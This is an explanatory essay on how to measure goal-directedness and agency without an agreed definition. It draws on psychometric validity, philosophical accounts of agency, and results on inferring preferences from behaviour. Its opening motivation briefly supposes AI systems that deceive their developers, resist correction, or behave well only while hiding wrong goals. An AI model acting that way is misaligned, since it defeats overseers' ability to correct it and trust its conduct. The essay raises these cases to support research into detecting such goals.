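# Measuring goal-directedness without an agreed definition of agency

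## What would ground truth for goal-directedness be?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at an outcome. A thermostat, a foraging animal and a person saving for a house all bring about particular results. Most people would rank them from less to more goal-directed but couldn't say exactly what they were ranking. Agency is the wider capacity to act, and most definitions of it include goal-directedness along with further conditions that differ between authors. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers would like to replace the rough ranking with a measurement, especially for language models, the programs behind chatbots, now that developers give these models tools and leave them to carry out long tasks alone.

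Arguments that an AI system might deceive its developers or resist correction usually assume that the system is pursuing something. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, cite work that traces individual, systemic and catastrophic risks to agentic systems, and they note that some prominent researchers want developers to build explicitly non-agentic ones. Checking whether a developer had succeeded would require a way to tell the two kinds of system apart. Oversight also requires a way to identify goals, because a system with the wrong ones might behave well for as long as good behaviour served them. Goal-directedness may also matter for moral status, because on some views a being with goals of its own has interests that others ought to weigh. Yet Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language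 Model Agents*, write that no established methodology exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

### A mouse and some cheese

MacDermott and colleagues use a simple example. A mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not. If it moves towards the cheese eight times in ten, is it seeking the cheese?

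The mouse's *policy* is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that maps what it observes to what it does. When the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. When the cheese is on the right, these probabilities are reversed. A complete policy describes everything the mouse would do in this setting, but not why it would do it.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that an observer thinks the mouse favours. If cheese counts as +1 and no cheese as −1, the mouse averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that moved at random would average 0, and one that never missed would average 1. The values +1 and −1 are the observer's hypothesis about the mouse, not measurements of it.

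A *causal model* sets out which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. This one has three variables: the cheese's position, the mouse's movement, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The position influences the movement, because the mouse observes it, and both influence whether the mouse gets the cheese. The model is useful for predicting what happens when somebody interferes. An onlooker who sees the mouse go left can expect it to find cheese there 80% of the time, since the mouse usually goes left because the cheese is there. If an experimenter pushes the mouse left regardless of what it has observed, the figure drops to 50%, because the push cuts the link between the cheese's position and the movement. Correlations alone would not have revealed this difference. MacDermott and colleagues use causal models because they take pursuing a goal to mean having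 a particular effect on the world, a view they describe as common in philosophy but not universal.

So we know the mouse's full policy and the behaviour that follows from it. It is still an open question whether the mouse is seeking the cheese, and it is not obvious what further fact would answer it.

### Labels nobody can look up

*Ground truth* means the correct answers, known independently of a measure, that people use to check the measure. For example, a program might read scans and predict which tumours are malignant. For many of those patients, a pathologist also examines a biopsy under a microscope. People can compare the program's predictions with the biopsy results and count the cancers it missed and the false alarms it raised. Biopsies can be wrong, and pathologists disagree about borderline slides. But for most slides they agree on what they are trying to find out, and the biopsy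 result doesn't depend on the program.

The mouse has no biopsy, and there are two quite different reasons why that might be so.

One difficulty is that labels can be hard to obtain. If everyone agreed that a mouse seeks cheese when a certain pattern of brain activity represents the cheese and drives its legs, detecting that pattern would still take electrodes, money and patience. Many sciences work with labels like this, and the labels tend to get cheaper.

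The other is that people can disagree about what makes a label correct. Suppose electrodes recorded every neuron in the mouse's brain. One researcher holds that the mouse seeks the cheese if treating it as a cheese-seeker predicts its movements well, so she doesn't need the recordings. Her colleague's answer depends on whether the mouse would change course if walking to the cheese stopped bringing it any. They could share every recording and still label the same mouse differently. The definitions of agency in the literature differ at least as much as these two criteria do.

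Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction for evaluating AI systems in general. Borrowing from political science, they separate the loose cluster of meanings around a word from the explicit definition a researcher settles on, and both of these from the instrument and the numbers it produces. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher might define it by a list of linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to an animal, and pay annotators to count them. If a critic objects that the annotators miscounted, the dispute is operational, and better annotators will fix the problem. They won't help if the critic objects that the list leaves out common slurs, because that dispute is conceptual.

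For goal-directedness, disagreement about the concept is a deeper problem than scarce labels, because every remedy for scarcity, such as more trials or finer recordings, works only once people know what a label should record. It is easy to hide this problem by picking one definition, labelling a set of systems by it and reporting how often a measure agrees with the labels. The resulting accuracy figure looks just like the tumour program's. Wallach and colleagues warn that widespread use of a set of labels does not show that anyone validated them.

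### How psychologists check a test without an answer key

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem before. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what testers should investigate before publishing a test, and found that its usual notions of validity did not work for personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the resulting idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

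Testers usually judged a test against a *criterion*, an independent measure they accepted as the standard. For example, a multiple-choice spelling test is good if its scores agree with pupils' scores on dictation. But many tests aim to measure a *construct*, which Cronbach and Meehl define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", such as anxiety or hostility. Nobody observes a construct directly, and the available criteria may be no better than the test. In one of their examples, a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a printed figure are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly for straightening a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that counting dots may be just as good a sample of rigidity as straightening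 blotters.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed *construct validity* for such cases. It is the degree to which evidence and theory together support reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. In their hypothetical example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. If someone cites it as proof that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations are possible, such as that the test measures academic ambition. The investigator therefore checks other correlations. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend.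 No single correlation serves as ground truth the way the biopsy does. The case for anxiety rests on the whole pattern and on a theory of anxiety that predicts it. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observations its *nomological network*.

Their most encouraging example is the thermometer. People first judged temperature by their sense of hot and cold, which is unreliable. The expansion of mercury roughly matched those judgements, and observers agreed more about the mercury than about what they felt. Melting points of the same material also came out nearly constant. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands with heat, and by then people no longer treated touch as the criterion for temperature. A field can therefore develop a good instrument from bad initial judgements. The precedent is demanding, though,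 because mercury was accepted for making other regularities sharper. A goal-directedness score would have to do something similar, for instance by improving predictions of what a system does in untried situations.

A measure can be *reliable* without being valid. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, whereas validity shows in agreement between methods as different as possible. For example, Caban (2026) reports in *Measurement Without Validity* that AI agents that did nothing passed one set of airline-booking tasks 38% of the time. A scoring rule can give such passes with perfect consistency, and so can several judges if they all see the same distorted record.

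Campbell and Fiske asked for two kinds of evidence. *Convergent* evidence is agreement with independent measures of the same construct, and *discriminant* evidence is separation from measures of different constructs. They reanalysed published data and found that tests often failed to supply both. In one of the studies, from 1937, Anderson had measured hunger and thirst in animals with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. The correlation between the two devices was 0.48 for hunger and 0.33 for thirst. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated with each other at 0.87, about as closely as each correlated with itself on a retest. Much of what the wheel measured was therefore an effect of the device rather than of hunger or thirst specifically.

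Likewise, two goal-directedness scores computed from the same simulated maze may agree because they share a maze. Ability is the construct most likely to contaminate such a score. A mouse with a poor sense of smell can want cheese and repeatedly fail to find it. Arghal and colleagues make the equivalent point about AI agents, whose consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. A score that actually ranks systems by skill fails the discriminant test, even if it converges with other scores that do the same.

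AI researchers have begun to apply these standards to their own work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies on construct validity. To earn the top mark, a study must define its construct precisely, with clear boundaries, show agreement with related measures (or acknowledge that none exist yet), and distinguish the construct from similar ones, such as strategic deception from mere flattery of the user. Ordinary practice falls far short of this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that, in a review by Bean and colleagues, more than half of the AI benchmarks used contested definitions or none, and developers had reported no construct validation for a little under half.

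### Two limits

Cronbach and Meehl's method doesn't need a criterion, but it does need some agreement about the construct. In their example, one person uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will then persuade the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that unless the users of a construct accept roughly the same network of laws, "public validation is impossible".

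The two researchers with the mouse are in this position. Suppose a measure gives the mouse a high score, and the mouse keeps walking to the cheese after the experimenter has sealed it under glass. The researcher who cares about prediction thinks the score was right, because the cheese still predicts where the mouse goes. Her colleague takes the same result as proof that the measure does not work. Cronbach and Meehl advise researchers to state the theory behind a measure clearly enough for others to accept or reject that theory. Those who reject it must validate the measure again for themselves.

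*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) objects to judging validity by patterns of correlation. It argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. If the keenest cheese-seekers in a sample of mice also happened to have the sharpest noses, a test of smell would correlate strongly with every measure of cheese-seeking but would still measure smell. A defender of the older approach can answer that discriminant evidence would expose the mistake, but it would do so only if the sample included some keen mice with blocked noses. Borsboom and colleagues recommend studying the process by which the attribute produces the score.

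The first clause of Borsboom and colleagues' definition, that the attribute being measured exists, is hard to establish for goal-directedness. Philosophers dispute whether having a goal is a fact about a system or only a useful way of describing it. Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, distinguishes construct validity, which belongs to a measure in relation to a construct, from what Stone calls construct legitimacy, which belongs to the construct itself. A researcher might show that a score faithfully follows one definition of cheese-seeking without settling whether that definition is legitimate. By Borsboom and colleagues' standard, the score would not yet count as valid, because nobody would have shown that the attribute exists.

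## Which definitions of agency are in use, and where do they disagree?

Researchers would have to define agency before they could show that it exists, and everyday usage doesn't help them much. In software engineering, according to *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), "agentic AI" is a technical term for systems that reason, use tools and pursue goals with some autonomy. Philosophers who write about agency mostly ask about intentions and whether mental states cause what an agent does. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) use the word for a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, which a system may have only to some degree. Accounts also disagree about whether agency includes goal-directedness. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that a 2004 model by Floridi and Sanders leaves it out, while accounts of "minimal agency"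 require it.

Six proposals are definite enough to try on a particular system. (A seventh, the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues, turns on whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.)

### Beliefs, desires and what they cause

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance means using the laws of physics, as people do to predict the weather. The design stance means relying on what the thing was designed to do, which is how people usually predict a computer. The *intentional stance* means treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. In one of his examples, a chess-playing computer's opponent could in principle work out its next move from the circuits or the program, but it is far easier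 to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will find a good move.

On Dennett's view, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a great variety of its behaviour. He sets no condition on the system's internals. Strictly, he is defining what it is to have beliefs and desires, but his definition also serves as a definition of agency because most people use "agent" to mean roughly a thing that acts on its beliefs and desires.

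The definition is broad enough that Dennett sometimes extends the stance even to a thermostat, as *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books reports. On this view, the thermostat closed the switch because it wanted the room at 65 degrees and thought the room was colder. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test, the *unity condition*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers all of that behaviour and nothing else. "It wants food" does, which justifies the attribution. An ordinary thermostat would fail the test because one mechanism accounts for every time it switches.

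Most philosophers of action start with intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out a standard conception, which explains action in terms of intention, and a standard theory, which holds that an action is intentional because the agent's mental states caused it. Donald Davidson, the theory's best-known defender, held that something a person does is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose a woman jerks her head to shake an insect off her ear, and her companion takes the movement for agreement. The same movement was intentional as an attempt to get rid of the insect and unintentional as a sign of agreement, so it was an action. If a muscle spasm had moved her head, the movement would not have been intentional under any description.

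Davidson brought in causes because people often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. He argued that the reason they act on is the one that causes the action. To count as an agent, a system therefore needs states that really are beliefs and desires and that produce its behaviour, and successful prediction doesn't guarantee either. Critics object that the theory is too strict, because some beings seem able to act without being capable of intentional action.

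### A standard of its own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) object in *Defining Agency* that most definitions in cognitive science and AI use terms as unclear as "agent". For example, defining an agent as a system that tries to fulfil goals leaves "trying" and "goals" unexplained. They start from a description they hope is uncontroversial, in which a system does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions for agency that are each necessary and together sufficient.

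The first is *individuality*, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a pen and a lamp as a "workplace", but nothing about those objects makes them a single system. The argument is that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would also be an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds the membrane that encloses it.

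They call the next condition *interactional asymmetry*, meaning that the system must be the active source of what happens between it and its environment. Two simpler versions of this idea fail. An agent need not supply the energy for its actions, since a gliding bird travels mostly on the wind's. Nor can statistics about what influences what always pick out the agent, because, apart from a split second at the start, a person diving off a cliff moves much like a person falling off it. So they settle for something weaker than causation. Let *S* be the state of the system and *E* the state of the environment. Each changes at a rate that depends on both:

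dS/dt = F(S, E)  and  dE/dt = G(S, E)

These equations hold under a set of background conditions *Q*, and so far the relation is symmetrical. An agent can, for some interval, change part of *Q* itself:

Δp = H(S), where *p* belongs to *Q*

The diver's leg muscles replace solid ground with free fall, and gravity does the rest.

*Normativity*, the remaining condition, requires that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in that person but have no goal, so they aren't actions. A planet doesn't meet the condition either, because it can't fail to obey gravity. A cell does, because it falls apart unless it keeps taking in material, which makes some circumstances good for it and others bad, regardless of who observes it.

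Barandiaran and colleagues combine these ideas and define an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other and would run down in isolation. The network must also adjust its own interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. By their definition, a kitten warmed by its mother is not the agent of the warming, because the mother does the warming, even though the warmth meets a standard set by the kitten's own body. A bacterium that swims towards food to keep its metabolism running meets all three conditions. The definition doesn't require life, and the processes might be neural patterns or social habits. But a system that only optimises a function somebody else has fixed does not qualify.

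### Rules that change

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose one condition that agents must meet on a range of plausible definitions, rather than a complete definition. They worry that judging agency by behaviour counts mimicry as agency and mistakes bad luck for inability, since the best player at a poker table can still lose. They therefore look at how a system transforms its input, *I*, into its output, *R*. Below, ε is random noise.

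- Class I: R(t) = α(t)·I(t) + ε(t). The gain α may drift over time but never depends on the input. Anyone who knows the gain can work back from the output to the input, apart from the noise.
- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The rule *T* can filter the input or cut it off at a threshold, so the input may no longer be recoverable. The system may also hold a memory. The rule itself stays the same.
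- Class III: the rule now varies with time, and T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t)). Each output helps to set the rule that the next input will meet.

Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, but that belonging to Class III is not enough. They illustrate the difference between Class III and other systems with simulations of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has previously received. An ordinary memristor driven by a regular wave repeatedly traces the same loop of voltage and current, which shows memory under a fixed rule. When they add slow averages of the component's own activity and let these adjust the strength and offset of its input, the loop drifts. Even an electrical component can therefore belong to Class III, so the condition excludes less than it might seem to. They also say that such adaptivity can count as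 a minimal expression of agency, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it isn't sufficient. They hold that whether a system is an agent depends on the system itself, and reject Abel and colleagues' view that it depends on the observer's frame of reference.

### Where purposes and abilities come from

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) distinguishes organisms from AI agents by the source of their purposes. He grants that both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which are only links in chains of causes. But he thinks AI agents currently act for purposes that come from outside them, while organisms have purposes of their own. He thinks this holds even when an AI system pursues goals that people didn't intend. His account allows, in principle, that non-living things could have purposes of their own. He sees tiny hints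 that AI systems could acquire them, and thinks people have a choice about whether to develop AI in that direction.

Shea is classifying purposes here, so on his view a system can be an agent without having purposes of its own. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree, with systems becoming more agentive as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose.

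Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, want to establish where automation ends and agency begins, partly so that people can tell what there is to fear from agency. They compare systems on five dimensions: goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They call a system *agentic* if its competence lies in workflows that engineers have built around it, and *agentive* if its abilities arise from structures inside it. They reserve genuine agency for agentive systems. For example, a coding assistant may finish a job with the help of a surrounding program that splits the job into steps, decides when to run the tests and stores notes between sessions, but much of the organisation is then outside the model. Downes (2026), a commentator on learning technology, quotes their view that a more complete notion of agency includes continuous learning, in which the agent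 updates its own parameters from experience in use.

Xing and colleagues' distinction would be difficult to measure from behaviour. If a developer trained a model to do the planning that a separate program used to do for it, the new system might behave exactly like the old one and still be closer to agentive.

### Five systems, six verdicts

The table applies each definition to a rock, a household thermostat, a chess engine, a bacterium swimming towards food, and a language model acting through tools. The language model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, stay fixed while it works. "Stated" marks a verdict that the definition's proponents have given, either for that system or for a class that plainly includes it. The other verdicts come from applying the definition.

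| Definition | Rock | Thermostat | Chess engine | Bacterium | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance: do beliefs and desires predict it well? | No | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes | Yes, where the predictions hold |
| Standard theory: do its mental states cause its actions? | No | No | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Organisational account: does it maintain itself by its own norms? | No | No | No | Yes (stated) | No |
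| Class III: does its activity change its rules? (necessary only) | No | No (stated) | No | Yes | Depends on the reading |
| Shea: whose purposes does it have? | None (stated) | Imposed | Imposed | Its own | Imposed (stated) |
| Xing and colleagues: is it agentive? | No | No | No | Unclear | No, agentic (stated) |

Every definition excludes rocks, so that example doesn't help anybody choose between the definitions. Physics already predicts what a rock will do, and attributing desires to it adds nothing to the prediction.

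A thermostat is an agent only under the intentional stance; it does not meet the unity condition. If it fails to keep a room warm, the failure affects the householder but not the thermostat, because nothing in the thermostat depends on the temperature it maintains.

The two definitions that use beliefs and desires treat the chess engine differently. Dennett's requires only that attributing beliefs and desires to the engine predicts its moves. On the standard theory, the verdict depends on whether the internal numbers that rank positions and cause the engine's moves amount to a desire to win, and philosophers disagree about what a state must be like to count as a desire. The engine fails the organisational account because losing makes no difference to whether it keeps running. It also fails the Class III test, provided its rules for searching and scoring positions don't change.

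The organisational account counts a bacterium as an agent because its activity keeps it alive, whereas the standard theory does not, because there is no need to attribute intentions to it. The bacterium also appears to meet the Class III condition, because its receptors adjust their sensitivity in response to recent activity. Xing and colleagues compare AI systems with natural agents such as humans, and it is unclear how a bacterium would score on identity or decision-making, though whatever structures it has are its own.

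The definitions disagree most about the language model. If someone asks it to book a flight, they can predict a good deal of what it does next by supposing that it wants to book one. But it fails the organisational account because engineers draw its boundary and choose the function its training optimises, and other people keep its servers running. A program that earned the money for its own servers, and stopped when the money ran out, would come closer to meeting that account. Barandiaran and colleagues could still ask whether its parts need one another to keep going, as a cell's do.

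Fixed weights count against the language model most clearly on Xing and colleagues' account, because they prevent it from updating its parameters from experience. Kagan and colleagues' Class III test is harder to apply. The model's output and any tool results become part of the text it reads before its next step, so its past output affects how it handles new input. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks in Class III, and these also carry information from step to step even when their weights are frozen, which suggests that the language model belongs there too. But they put the ordinary memristor in Class II because its law keeps the same form while its stored state changes, and the same could be said of the language model.

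The underlying difficulty is purely mathematical, because anyone can rewrite a Class III system as a fixed rule acting on a larger state, by counting *T* as part of the state and *G* as the fixed rule. Whether something is a changing rule or a changing state then depends on how the modeller divides up the system. Barandiaran and colleagues admit a similar problem with their own equations, where the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a parameter or a variable.

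### One thermostat in two classes

The thermostat's entry in the Class III row contains a smaller ambiguity. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" as examples of Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats as examples of Class II, but engineers use "bang-bang" for a controller that switches between fully on and fully off, so the two labels describe much the same device.

The definitions don't settle which class is right. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is below 18 degrees. It has no memory, which fits the description of Class I. But its output is "on" at both 17 and 10 degrees, so the output doesn't determine the temperature. That rules out Class I, and the definition of Class II explicitly allows thresholding. Many real thermostats also have a gap between the temperatures at which they switch on and off. Inside the gap, the output depends on what the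 device was doing before, which is a simple form of memory and another reason to choose Class II. This gap might distinguish the two examples, but the paper doesn't say so.

The simulation doesn't help, because a timer switches the simulated thermostat between two levels of gain at regular intervals, regardless of its input. The simulated thermostat satisfies the Class I equation, but it lacks a thermostat's defining feature, the response to temperature.

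The confusion is harmless for an ordinary thermostat, since neither class qualifies for agency, but it matters for one that adjusts its own threshold. Kagan and colleagues say that a thermostat that does this dynamically is still in Class I. An adjustment that follows a clock is at least independent of the device's activity, but one based on the device's record of its own past heating seems to fit the equation for Class III exactly. Two researchers could therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about whether the same thermostat meets a necessary condition for agency.

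### Disagreements about words and disagreements about things

A disagreement is *verbal* when people use one word for different properties, and *substantive* when they give rival accounts of the same property. A common test is to restate the dispute without the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains.

Most of the disagreement over the thermostat is verbal. Dennett's followers and Barandiaran and colleagues can agree that attributing a desire for 65 degrees predicts what the thermostat does, and that it doesn't maintain itself. They differ only over which of these facts should decide whether to call it an "agent". Similarly, Shea is willing to call a language model an agent and proponents of the organisational account are not, but both hold that its purposes or norms come from outside. The difference between "agentic" in software engineering and "agency" in philosophy is also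 verbal. Shea uses even "agentive" differently from Xing and colleagues. He means something that systems can have more or less of, while they mean systems whose abilities arise from within. Researchers can deal with such disagreements by naming the property they measured or by reporting a profile of several properties.

Dennett and Davidson would still disagree if they stopped using the word "agent", because they have different accounts of what it takes to want something. Dennett thinks a chess engine need only be predictable in the right way to want to win. The standard theory, associated with Davidson, requires an actual desire that causes the engine's moves. This disagreement is substantive and bears directly on goal-directedness.

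Another substantive question is where norms come from. Barandiaran and colleagues agree with Shea that organisms have standards or purposes of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues trace these to an organism's need to maintain its fragile organisation. Shea says that purposes arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour, and that AI systems might one day develop their own. If the two accounts implied different answers about whether a future machine had its own purposes, at least one would be wrong about what makes a purpose a system's own.

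Kagan and colleagues' proposal is easier to test because it makes a claim about other people's definitions. Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, mention cells that maintain themselves by pumping ions across their membranes. If a simulated cell met all of their conditions for agency while following a rule that never changed, agency in their sense would not require belonging to Class III.

Whether these disagreements are verbal or substantive is itself disputed. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that agency is a genuine kind whose essential property is the ability to model the outcomes of different possible actions. If that is right, people who call thermostats agents are making a mistake about the world, much like people who take pyrite for gold. A chess engine that searches ahead would count as an agent because it models the outcomes of moves it might make, while a bacterium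 that only compares the present concentration of food with the recent past probably wouldn't. The organisational account gives the opposite verdicts. Gold counts as a kind because its atomic structure explains its colour, its weight and how it reacts with acids. A defender of the functional kind would have to show that modelling outcomes explains a comparable range of other features in animals and machines.

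## Is there a fact about whether a system has goals?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of modelling choices that the observer must make first and that the system does not dictate. If this is right, two researchers could give the same thermostat different labels without either of them making a mistake. The paper therefore rejects an assumption made by people who regard agency as a genuine kind, that whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on who is looking.

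### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel and colleagues adapt four conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adjust what it does in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of these conditions.

An observer has to choose where the thermostat ends. The boundary could enclose only the box on the wall, include the boiler, or leave out the temperature sensor and treat it as part of the surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick counts as part of the person or part of the world depending on how the person is using it. They also cite work by Jiang on learning programs, in which moving the boundary between program and environment can change which policy is optimal. Once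 the boundary is fixed, the observer still has to choose which side is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function that takes a history of actions and observations and gives probabilities for the next action. An environment does the same for the next observation, so swapping the two labels turns every agent into an environment. These definitions therefore allow the room to be the agent and the thermostat its environment, since the room takes in heating and produces temperatures.

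We can also choose what to count as the source of an action. When the heating comes on, the cause might be the switch, the cold air or the householder who set the dial. In some cases the source seems clear, as when a bird beats its wings or a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. But Kenton and colleagues, who developed a causal method for discovering agents, say that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes, so the same system can contain an agent under one list of variables and none under another.

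Suppose a thermostat is broken and always outputs "set the room to 20 degrees". Its behaviour fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, just as a rock's behaviour fits the goal of rolling downhill. Most people would dismiss these goals as meaningless, but they need a principle for doing so, such as requiring that a goal help somebody predict the system. Abel and colleagues argue that this principle comes from the observer.

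Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A working thermostat seems to adapt because its output differs at 17 and 21 degrees, but it also seems to follow a fixed rule because its output is the same whenever the room is at 17 degrees. Adaptation is one of the four conditions that agency requires, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency also depends on the frame of reference.

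### Does needing a frame make the answer arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they offer no formal definition of a frame and no proof. Their conclusion covers any measurement of any system, but their premises are more modest. They claim only that two plausible sets of variables sometimes give different answers about the source of action, that adaptation depends on the frame for "many" systems, and that goals depend on it for "nearly all". So every frame anyone would seriously propose could still classify a rock the same way.

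They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which doesn't follow from the need to make one. Velocity depends on a frame too. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures for the passenger's speed are correct. People can still measure velocity because everyone who uses the same frame gets the same number, and because there is a rule for converting between frames. At ordinary speeds, the rule is to add the velocity of the train.

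Agency has no such conversion rule yet, and Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. So the comparison with velocity shows only that a frame-dependent property can be measured. But fixing some of the choices can reveal real differences between systems. Suppose two observers agree to treat temperature as a thermostat's input and heating as its output. If they open a window on a cold day, a working thermostat's output will change and a broken one's won't. The observers will agree on which thermostat responded, even if they disagree about whether a system needs to respond like this to have a goal.

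Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so it could not be an objective feature of anything. The objection points to an unwelcome consequence of the view but doesn't show which premise is false. It treats dependence on a frame as dependence on somebody's opinion, but a train's velocity relative to the track is the same whatever anyone thinks. Their own Class III test also depends on how the modeller divides up the system.

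*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also looks for agency inside the system. It notes that when people model agents from outside, their verdicts may vary with the level of agency they assume, and it repeats Barandiaran and colleagues' regress argument about boundaries. It therefore tries to define a mechanism by which a system starts its own actions. Researchers could then look for that mechanism, but they would still have to agree that agency consists in starting one's own actions.

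### Three mice with one policy

The choice about goals matters most for measurement, and here there are mathematical results. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation could work out what the person wants. They split the explanation of behaviour into two parts. One is a *reward function*, which works like a utility function and gives a number to each action in each situation. The other is a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and π the policy, then

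p(R) = π

The observer sees only π. Their argument carries over to the mouse and the cheese. Suppose, for simplicity, that the mouse now always moves towards the cheese. At least three explanations fit:

| Mouse | Utility of cheese | Utility of no cheese | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cheese-seeker | +1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest utility |
| Anti-rational cheese-avoider | −1 | +1 | Takes the option with the lowest utility |
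| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Heads for the smell of cheese, whatever the utilities |

All three mice do the same thing in every trial, so more trials won't tell them apart. More generally, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. This matters to anyone who wants to act on the mouse's behalf, because giving it cheese is best for the seeker, worst for the avoider, and makes no difference to the creature of habit.

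Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the avoider or the creature of habit. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The avoider is the seeker with two minus signs added, so its program is barely longer. The creature of habit's program is also short, because any program that specifies the seeker's planner and reward function can also compute the seeker's policy, and the habit consists only of that policy.

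They think the problem is worse for humans, because a sensible account of a person is probably more complex than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what somebody will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They offer the claim about humans as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. The other results assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short to write.

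Yet people constantly judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, that they can't have learned from observation alone. A biologist might reject the idea that a mouse is trying to avoid cheese and failing, because such an animal would be a strange product of evolution. That is a good reason, but it relies on facts about the mouse's ancestors, so it wouldn't apply to a new kind of machine.

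The theorem is about behaviour, so it leaves open what the mouse's brain might show. If nothing in the brain represented the value of cheese, the case for habit would be stronger. The seeker and the avoider are harder to tell apart. Suppose certain neurons fire faster for cheese and the mouse moves towards whatever makes them fire fastest. The same mouse can be described as a seeker, by calling the firing rate "value", or as an avoider, by calling the negative of that rate "value". These descriptions would differ in substance only if value did something else in the mouse, such as producing pleasure or distress.

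### What experiments can recover

Constant utility functions are another problem. If every outcome is worth zero to the mouse, every policy is equally good, and therefore optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no series of experiments can exclude this explanation. Experiments also can't distinguish a utility function from a rescaled version of it, just as a shopper's choices don't depend on whether prices are in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh regard these ambiguities as superficial and are more interested in the ambiguity that arises because an agent has never faced a choice that would reveal its preferences.

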